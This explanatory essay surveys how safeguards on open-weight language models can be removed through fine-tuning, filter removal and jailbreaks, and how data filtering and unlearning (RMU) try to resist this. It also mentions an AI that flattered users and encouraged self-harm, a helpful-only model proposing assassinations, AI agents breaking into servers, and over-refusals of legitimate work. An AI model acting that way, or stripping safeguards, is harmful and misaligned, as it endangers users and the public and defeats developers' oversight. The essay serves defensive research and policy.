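# Making AI models resistant to misuse after release, and what it would take to avoid a blanket ban

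## The problem of misuse after release

Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, for example to prepare an attack with a biological weapon or to break into computer systems. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. How well a safeguard works depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or another provider controls, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Many safeguards that work reasonably well on a hosted model offer very little protection once the weights are public. Some people conclude that governments should ban the release of the most capable models, while others hope that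 researchers can build safeguards that survive release and make a ban unnecessary.

### Where a model's abilities and manners come from

A language model is a program that predicts text. It uses a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the developer splits an enormous body of text into small pieces called tokens, and the network guesses each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network comes to encode grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of science, because these improve its predictions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite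 evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmful and legitimate ends. For example, text that covers virology or network security well enough to help a student may also help an attacker.

A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers make it behave like one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview written for policymakers when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, describes the usual methods. Developers collect example questions with suitable answers and train the model to imitate them. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers and training makes highly scored kinds of answer more frequent.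 Developers can use the same methods to train a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4 to reject requests for instructions for cyberattacks. Clifford notes that a model trained this way also declines some harmless requests.

Pretraining and fine-tuning change the same set of numbers, the model's weights, so its refusals are not stored in a separate file that the developer could lock. Anyone who has the weights has both the model's knowledge and its refusals, and can continue training from where the developer stopped.

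### Doing what the user wants, and refusing some users

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, includes both making a model do what its user wants and making it refuse certain users, two aims that are easily confused. They don't conflict in most conversations, because a company that sells a chatbot wants its customers to get what they ask for, but they do conflict when a customer asks for help with a weapon.

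GPT-4's training shows that making a model do what its user asks is different from making it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI first trained the model only to be as helpful as possible. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recounts an outside tester's experience with this version, which tried to satisfy every request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to sell this version, but it was well aligned in one sense, since it did what the user asked. The model learned to refuse such requests in a second round of training, which aimed to make it harmless.

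Guest et al. call the underlying difficulty the "bad principal problem". A principal, a term borrowed from economics, is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. If an AI system's principal wants to cause harm, better alignment makes the harm easier, because the system becomes more useful to the principal and less likely to fail in a way that hurts them. The risk of such a failure might otherwise have been a reason not to use the system.

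Guest and colleagues note that this problem arises only when the person attempting the misuse is the model's principal. OpenAI, rather than the user, is the principal of the model behind ChatGPT. The more closely that model follows OpenAI's intentions, the more reliably it refuses a user who wants to build a weapon. Progress in alignment therefore mostly helps prevent misuse on hosted services.

Publishing the weights removes this protection because it lets the user become the principal. Anyone with the weights can make a copy that follows their own wishes instead of the developer's. According to Guest and colleagues, in 2023 this took a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers, while building one of the most powerful models from scratch took tens of millions of dollars and considerable expertise. So for most would-be misusers, the cheapest way to get a powerful and obedient model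 is to modify one that somebody else has released. For this reason, Guest and colleagues expected limits on access to weights to matter more than limits on who may build models. This also means that success at the first aim of alignment does not deliver the second, because the new principal benefits from all the work that made the model capable and cooperative.

### Hosted and open-weight release compared

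The two forms of release differ on four points that matter for misuse.

Monitoring is the most obvious safeguard lost when a model's weights are released. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can look for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a system it oversees. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer can't see their requests. Researchers studying how far a model has spread, or what people do with it, lack the same information.

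A second difference is that users of open-weight models can avoid filters that sit outside the model. Providers of hosted models commonly add classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous, and users cannot turn these off. A developer can publish a classifier together with open weights, which may help honest businesses that want one, but users don't have to run it. According to Clifford, switching such filters off takes a few lines of code.

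Releasing a model's weights also lets users modify them, which users of a hosted model cannot do directly. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Casper and colleagues point out that several experiments have defeated safeguards this way, but the provider can at least inspect the training data that customers submit and reject some of it. Nobody performs this check when the weights are open, so a person can attempt tampering in private and as often as they like. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to remove a safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that a determined user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can therefore only hope to make tampering burdensome. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to restore the dangerous ability while keeping the model useful.

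Finally, developers cannot recall open weights, which is perhaps the limitation with the gravest consequences when they have misjudged a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but copies already on other people's machines would still work. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in which a large group of technology companies argues against prohibiting open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

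Hosted models are not safe either. Users regularly find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Clifford recalls that people jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. But the provider of a hosted model can learn of a jailbreak and fix the weakness for every user at once.

The control that hosting gives developers can also hinder legitimate users. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on leading hosted models misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead. Open weights also allow researchers outside the large companies to study near-frontier models directly, as Casper and colleagues observe of DeepSeek's R1. Policymakers considering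 any rule against open weights would have to weigh these losses.

### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Hosting matters so much because refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but experiments suggest the model still has the ability to answer them.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks whose abilities could be specified exactly. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network to count how often certain letters occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, which had been rare in the earlier counting tasks, using strings in which b occurred exactly one more time than a. From its answers alone, the network seemed to have learned a new skill. But it answered poorly on strings without that pattern, and its internal activity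 showed that it was still counting the a's and had learned to add one. The paper calls this kind of thin addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

The researchers tested whether a network trained to count a's kept that ability after fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning had been gentle, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of the ability. A simple statistical readout could still recover the count of a's from the network's intermediate calculations. When retrained to count a's, the network reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 training steps, while a network that had never learned the task needed about 4,500 steps and larger adjustments at each step. Where b had been common in pretraining, the old skill came back within 100 to 1,000 steps.

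A second experiment came closer to refusal training. The researchers took language models that could write short children's stories and fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. One of their methods brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12 percent, which was also the figure for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Judged by output, the two models were equally ignorant. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, the fine-tuned model produced them in 56 percent of its stories and the control model in 31 percent. The ability had been there all along. (The control model did catch up by 3,000 steps, a warning that leaving something out of the training data may delay its return without preventing it.)

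These experiments used tiny models and artificial tasks, such as counting letters, that are very different from laboratory science. Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with larger adjustments sometimes changed a network more deeply, so fine-tuning tends to add only a wrapper but does not always do so. Later work on larger models qualifies these findings but does not overturn them. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusals on three models of eight to nine billion weights. The first used example answers, the second added written reasoning to justify each safety decision, and the third used preferences between answers. The method changed how refusal arises inside the model, so refusals need not always take the same shallow form. However, no method achieved all three properties the researchers wanted: refusals that do not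 depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. They advise against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defence for code-writing models, reviews earlier studies in which even a small amount of harmful fine-tuning substantially weakened a model's safety training. Some of that research also suggests that a model stripped of its refusals may still represent a request internally as harmful while answering it. Recognising harm and refusing to assist with it appear to be partly separate, and an attacker needs to disrupt only the refusal.

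Full-size models in public use have proved just as easy to change. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also gave dangerous answers. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and Meta declined to comment.

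Refusal training alone is therefore a weak safeguard for open weights. More ambitious methods target the dangerous knowledge itself. Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it, and unlearning is training meant to remove an ability the model already has.

### The argument for a ban

The case for prohibiting release rests on these facts about weights and refusals. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

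1. Some AI models have, or will have, abilities that would allow a user to cause harm on a very large scale.
2. Releasing such a model puts those abilities in everyone's hands, including the hands of people who want to cause that harm.
3. Those people can remove whatever safeguards the developer has built in.
4. Therefore governments must forbid such releases.

The first premise, a forecast about capabilities, has some support. Casper and colleagues note that developers of leading hosted models have reported nearing their own critical risk thresholds, and they cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. If those estimates hold, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model could reach a downloadable one within about a year. It is still unclear how much such a model would improve a real person's chance of completing a harmful task, which is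 known as uplift.

For open weights, the second premise is close to true by definition. Releases still differ in marginal risk, meaning the risk each one adds to what people can already do with existing models and other means. A model no more capable than ten others already in circulation adds little risk.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the expected harm outweighs what the public would lose and no milder measure would be enough. Clifford drew a more cautious conclusion from much the same facts: developers perhaps should not release sufficiently dangerous models until better safeguards exist. Research could one day meet that condition, whereas a blanket ban would forbid all models of a certain kind or power regardless of their safeguards.

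Alignment research bears on the third premise. It cannot change what publication means, and research that makes models more capable and cooperative, if anything, strengthens the first premise. But if a safeguard held up against the people described in the second premise, they would not get the dangerous ability by downloading the model, and the argument would fail at the third premise. The same test applies to a model that never learned the dangerous material. It lacks the ability when it is released, so the first premise may seem not to apply, but somebody with the weights can try to teach it what is missing.

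The third premise is also a matter of degree. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, then no safeguard will make the premise entirely false. But a safeguard can make removal harder, and the argument then depends on whether removal takes more money, skill and time than a dangerous user has, and whether there is an easier way to cause the same harm. Disagreement about bans is largely disagreement about these two questions.

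Partial progress carries a risk that Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". A developer has its own reasons not to release a plainly unsafe model. A moderately good safeguard may make release attractive to the developer while it is still bad for everyone else, because the company collects the profits and the public bears most of the risk. A safeguard that makes tampering somewhat harder could therefore increase misuse on balance, if it leads a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have kept on its servers.

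### Three kinds of ban

"Ban" can refer to at least three different rules, and people in the debate do not always make clear which one they mean.

A ban on open weights forbids publishing the weights but still allows hosted access. Export rules that China's government proposed in October 2026 draw the line in roughly the same place, though they would require approval for transfers abroad and would not prohibit publication outright. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the draft covers the country's largest models, with thresholds such as 10^26 arithmetic operations in training or two trillion weights, but would not restrict access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules were open for consultation until mid-November.

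A ban on deployment forbids offering the model to the public in any form, hosted or not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for a selective version, in which the government would have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. The following month he wrote for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. These positions are consistent because a rule against dangerous deployments depends on what a model can do, while a ban on open-weight models depends on how people obtain it.

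A ban on training forbids making the model at all. Guest and colleagues discuss less strict rules, such as controls on access to very large computing clusters and licences for developing powerful systems. Governments would deny these licences to actors likely to be malicious. Such rules address dangers that exist before any release, including theft of the weights and misuse by the developer.

The numbered argument most directly supports the first of these bans, because its third premise is most plausible when the attacker holds the weights. Someone who also wants to forbid hosted deployment has to show that monitoring and classifiers also fail badly enough to justify a ban. Someone who wants to forbid training has to show that developers cannot be trusted with the model or cannot protect it from theft. A tamper-resistant safeguard could considerably weaken the case for banning open weights,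 but it would do little against a malicious developer, who can train a model without one.

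## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, so the finished model should have no hidden ability that fine-tuning could bring back. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing subject, which should take more text and work than undoing refusal training. Researchers have spent the past two years trying to measure how much more.

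### How a filtering pipeline works

Even a modest language model trains on hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for people to read, and checking each one with a large AI model would be very expensive, so developers filter them in stages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail one such pipeline, designed to remove text on subjects, such as modifying viruses, that could help someone build a biological weapon.

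The first pass is a keyword search, which takes very little computing power. The researchers used a language model to collect specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on these subjects, and kept the 6,178 that were disproportionately common there compared with other biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, went into the training set without further filtering.

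Much of what a keyword search flags is harmless, such as a hospital's advice page that names two viruses. A classifier, which is a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, therefore estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain dangerous material. The pipeline removes documents that score above a chosen threshold.

Filtering leaves the training set smaller and with less science in it. The researchers filled part of the gap with documents that the keyword search had flagged and the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. The last step is to pretrain the model from scratch on the resulting data. Casper and colleagues point out that filtering mistakes may show up only at the end of a long training run, when fixing them can mean starting again.

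A filter's recall is the share of dangerous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it removes that are dangerous. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 documents are dangerous, and that a keyword search flags 800 documents, including 98 of the dangerous ones. Removing all 800 would give a recall of 98 percent but a precision of only about 12 percent, because 702 of them are harmless. If a classifier then checks the 800 and flags only 150, of which 90 are dangerous, precision rises to 60 percent and recall falls to 90 percent. This second step keeps 642 more harmless documents in the training data, along with eight more dangerous ones.

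The real keyword list performed similarly. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, it caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents, and 44 percent of the documents it flagged were dangerous. The second figure depends on how common dangerous documents are, so it may be quite different for ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove some harmless documents rather than miss dangerous ones.

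### What filtering did to a model's knowledge

To see how filtering affects a finished model, O'Brien and colleagues trained several copies of the same network, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion contained a larger share of scientific text and of questions with answers. One model trained on everything. Another was trained with the "strong filter", which removed every document that the keyword search flagged. The "weak filter" did the same in the first phase, but in the second phase it removed only flagged documents that the classifier also judged dangerous. Running the classifier in both phases, which took more computing power than any other arrangement they tried, added 0.83 percent to the computing power needed for training.

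The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent without any knowledge of the subject, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and compares how much probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

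| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first phase | none | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, second phase | none | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Dangerous knowledge, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They kept a little over half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown, though part of that remaining lead may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The higher average under the weak filter comes mostly from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

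The more important test for open weights was fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on text about the removed subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and report that the filtered models resisted throughout. By their account, attackers had consistently undone earlier defences within several hundred steps or fewer. They also compared their attack with those in ten earlier studies of this kind, where the longest ran for 3,000 steps and the shortest for eight.

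Filtering also withstood ordinary fine-tuning better than circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. Businesses routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, and doing so can unintentionally remove some safeguards.

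How much 10,000 training steps would hinder an attacker depends on which resources the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) takes a less favourable view of the same experiment, saying that it shows the lost ability returning within 10,000 steps, and puts the computing cost at under $100.

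Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The attack used an existing collection of 24,453 papers, chosen to be fairly harmless, from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Text that teaches dangerous techniques would probably be harder to put together, because the work takes expertise. Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate assumes that the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues add that the effect of text quality on the attack's success is poorly understood.

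If assembling a good training set on weapons takes expertise, filtering mainly stops people who lack it, and these are the people a capable model would help most. Somebody who can assemble the data already has much of the knowledge they might want from the model. But if even one such person trains the model on that data and shares the result, everyone else can download it.

### When the information arrives with the question

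Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information in its context, meaning the text available to it when it answers. That text may include documents the user pastes in or pages a search tool retrieves.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did poorly when they saw only the question and well when they also saw the summary, which contained the answer. The researchers' partial defence is that a person can also find any information a search tool can find, so the model adds little. This is fairly convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a task that requires understanding and combining many papers. A capable model is good at explaining and combining information, and the experiment did not test those abilities.

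Unlike filtering, circuit breaking often stopped models from answering even when they were given the summary. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to prompts full of worked examples and to interference with the model's internal activity, with little harm to its other abilities. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

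The researchers also trained models on false statements about dangerous biology, expecting this to make the truth harder to teach. It made almost no difference, and on several tests it raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology was enough to help the models guess.

On a hosted service, a model's ability to use information it is given could even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts. A provider that releases the weights openly can't control what users connect the model to.

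### Later experiments

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six ways of detecting it. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet given written instructions did best on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on a whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored nearly as well. When they added the large model as a second check, the filter failed, and a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest their test documents, which an AI model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

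Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model showed no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing on the WMDP questions, so it is hard to tell how much the same filter would remove from a stronger model. The team did not test whether fine-tuning or supplied text would restore the knowledge.

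Several studies from 2026 used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* but trained them at a range of sizes, which shows how the effects of filtering change with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field. Its filter judged individual tokens and hid only the medical ones from training. If a web page about gardening contains two sentences about an infection, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove the entire page. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to biology, the neighbouring field that Rathi and Radford wanted to preserve.

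The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins barely changed. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 in computing. These models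 are small, cheap to modify and usually released with open weights, so their developers have few other safeguards.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives an even lower figure for the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents amounting to a fifth of the training text, then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A filtered model with one billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly a three-thousandth of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*. The two tests are not equivalent, because *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, while a model can improve at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. A small unfiltered model is also easy to match. A figure for tamper resistance therefore means little unless one knows what ability the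 attacker had to recover.

Glarou and Jaggi made models more resistant by adjusting them, at regular intervals during pretraining, to predict some of the removed documents worse. An attacker then needed about two million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the models lost little general ability. The advantage over filtering grew with model size. Two million tokens is still less than one percent of what the *Deep Ignorance* attack used.

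### Why filtering may have failed in gpt-oss

Large companies also filter their training data, although they publish few details. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI researchers who fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst it could do found that the filtering was ineffective.

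Outsiders can't easily work out why. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the *Deep Ignorance* study, notes in its summary that none of the companies that report filtering describe their method, how much they removed or what effect it had. Stella Biderman, who leads the group, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. Other developers have not yet built such filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and adult content during pretraining, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

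Casper and colleagues propose a pattern to explain filtering's mixed record. In their reading of the research, filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets attitudes (such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests) or very narrow scientific topics.

There is reasonably good evidence that filtering works less well for attitudes than for precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models of 1.7 billion weights that other researchers had built, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning, and it was much easier to break with examples placed in the prompt. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small number of documents, whereas insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request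 takes no special knowledge. Some researchers go further and argue that a model has to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Filtering out knowledge, however, does not seem to make models harder to control. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical content could still tell medical text from other text. After training to refuse medical questions, the model whose medical tokens had been replaced with a blank marker refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

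The claim about narrow topics rests on thinner evidence, much of it from biological models. Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Wei, Siegel and Henderson present it in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* as a case where developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse, and Casper and colleagues cite the underlying study as an example of filtering that does not last. But broad filters have failed too, including one by Glarou and Jaggi that removed much of medicine. Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein, and in some models the close relatives of those proteins as well, but the lost capability was still easy to recover. A durable filter may need to cover a whole field, but that doesn't appear to be enough.

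The pattern also doesn't fit gpt-oss well, because biosecurity is technical knowledge, which filtering should work on. OpenAI's filter may have covered too little of it, but it seems at least as plausible that the filter missed text it was meant to remove. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this harmed the model's other abilities. Together with the failed second check in Anthropic's experiment, this suggests that results depend heavily on details that companies don't publish.

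Even a careful filter may not be able to remove some harmful abilities without also removing useful ones, because both draw on the same material. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as an unsettled case. In July 2026, Anthropic described a way to confine dual-use knowledge to parts of a model that its developer can switch off. It warns that some abilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering and its own, can separate them cleanly.

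### Whether larger models can infer what is missing

A model can still learn what a filter was meant to remove if the filter misses a few relevant passages, or if the model infers the missing material from text that is harmless in itself.

A model can learn more than expected from the small amount of dangerous text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrase in them. A model may also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text, which is harder to prevent because a filter that looks for dangerous subjects leaves that text in. Casper and colleagues cite several lines of research in which language models showed a surprising ability to piece together general knowledge from information scattered through their training data. They consider it an open question whether dangerous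 abilities can emerge this way from realistically filtered data.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, who cite another study that found the same in language models of up to five billion weights. These results are less reassuring than they first seem, because they all compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The gap between the two can widen as models grow even if the filtered model also gets better at the filtered subject.

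Maiwald and colleagues measured how well each protein model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest model, the unfiltered version's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, where 1 is perfect agreement. The filtered version had trained on no viral proteins, but its score still rose by 0.071, about 36 percent as much (with a wide uncertainty range of 13 to 60 percent). Much of what a larger model learns about other proteins presumably applies to viral ones too. A regulator would care mainly about what the filtered model can do, and on this measure it improved with size.

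Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool supplies, and they call for tests on models with more than seven billion weights. They think filtering would still be worth doing. A model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step produces a lot of written reasoning, which gives a provider's classifiers more to examine, though only if the model is hosted.

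Kyle O'Brien, the lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, is also sceptical about relying on his own method. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing material or put it in the model's context. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He thinks developers who want a future for open weights should invest immediately in techniques that stop a model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it in context. He believes this will take new science more than larger versions of known methods.

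## Removing an ability from a trained model

If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after training, removing it by filtering would mean training again from scratch on the filtered data. Unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result by training the finished model further, with a small fraction of the computation. The idea comes from privacy law, where the aim was to erase particular people's records from a model. Removing a whole subject is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the documents the model learned it from.

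Developers usually work with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the subject they want to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. They then train the finished model to do badly on the forget set without getting worse on the retain set.

### Hiding knowledge and deleting it

A model that no longer shows an ability may still have it, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment with plot twists. If it does, somebody who fine-tunes the model will recover the ability much more easily than if it had been removed.

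Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a small language model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model on English alone to represent perfect removal. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model, judged by its answers, had forgotten Korean.

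When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model in the same way, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The three models gave nearly the same answers before fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its old weights.

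The experiment used a network of only 100 million weights, and a whole language is a much broader ability than knowledge of one dangerous technique. Still, the result is a serious problem for unlearning methods that only train a model to change its outputs, because the network kept the ability even when it perfectly imitated a model without it.

### How representation misdirection works

The standard method in this field, now usually called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the test questions used in the filtering experiments.

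A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trains a second copy to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·u)‖² + α · ‖new(y) − old(y)‖²

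Here x is dangerous text and y is ordinary text. "Old" and "new" are the activations of the frozen copy and the trained copy at one chosen layer. The direction u sets where to push the activations, the number c sets how far, and α sets how much weight the second part gets. The double bars mean squaring each difference and adding the results.

Suppose activations were lists of only two numbers, the original model represented a word in a virology paper as (2, 1), and the push c·u was (0, 6). The first part of the loss would then be 36 if the trained model still produced (2, 1), and zero if it produced (2, 7). Later layers have never received (2, 7) there, so the model's output on the subject deteriorates. For a word in an article about football, the second part of the loss is zero only if the activations stay as they were.

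Li and colleagues chose the direction by comparing the model's activations when it was told it was a novice in a subject with its activations when it was told it was an expert. Lee and colleagues describe a form of RMU in which the direction is random. Li and colleagues took their dangerous text from biology papers and code repositories, and their ordinary text from Wikipedia. They changed the weights of only three layers, so the method took little enough computation to use on a model with 34 billion weights.

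WMDP, the test they published alongside it, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, the experts who wrote the questions asked about steps that come before dangerous work, neighbouring subjects or single components of a weapon. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those on MMLU, a broad test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both tests.

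| | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after RMU | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them left the biology score at 45.2 percent and lowered the model's MMLU score by almost five points.

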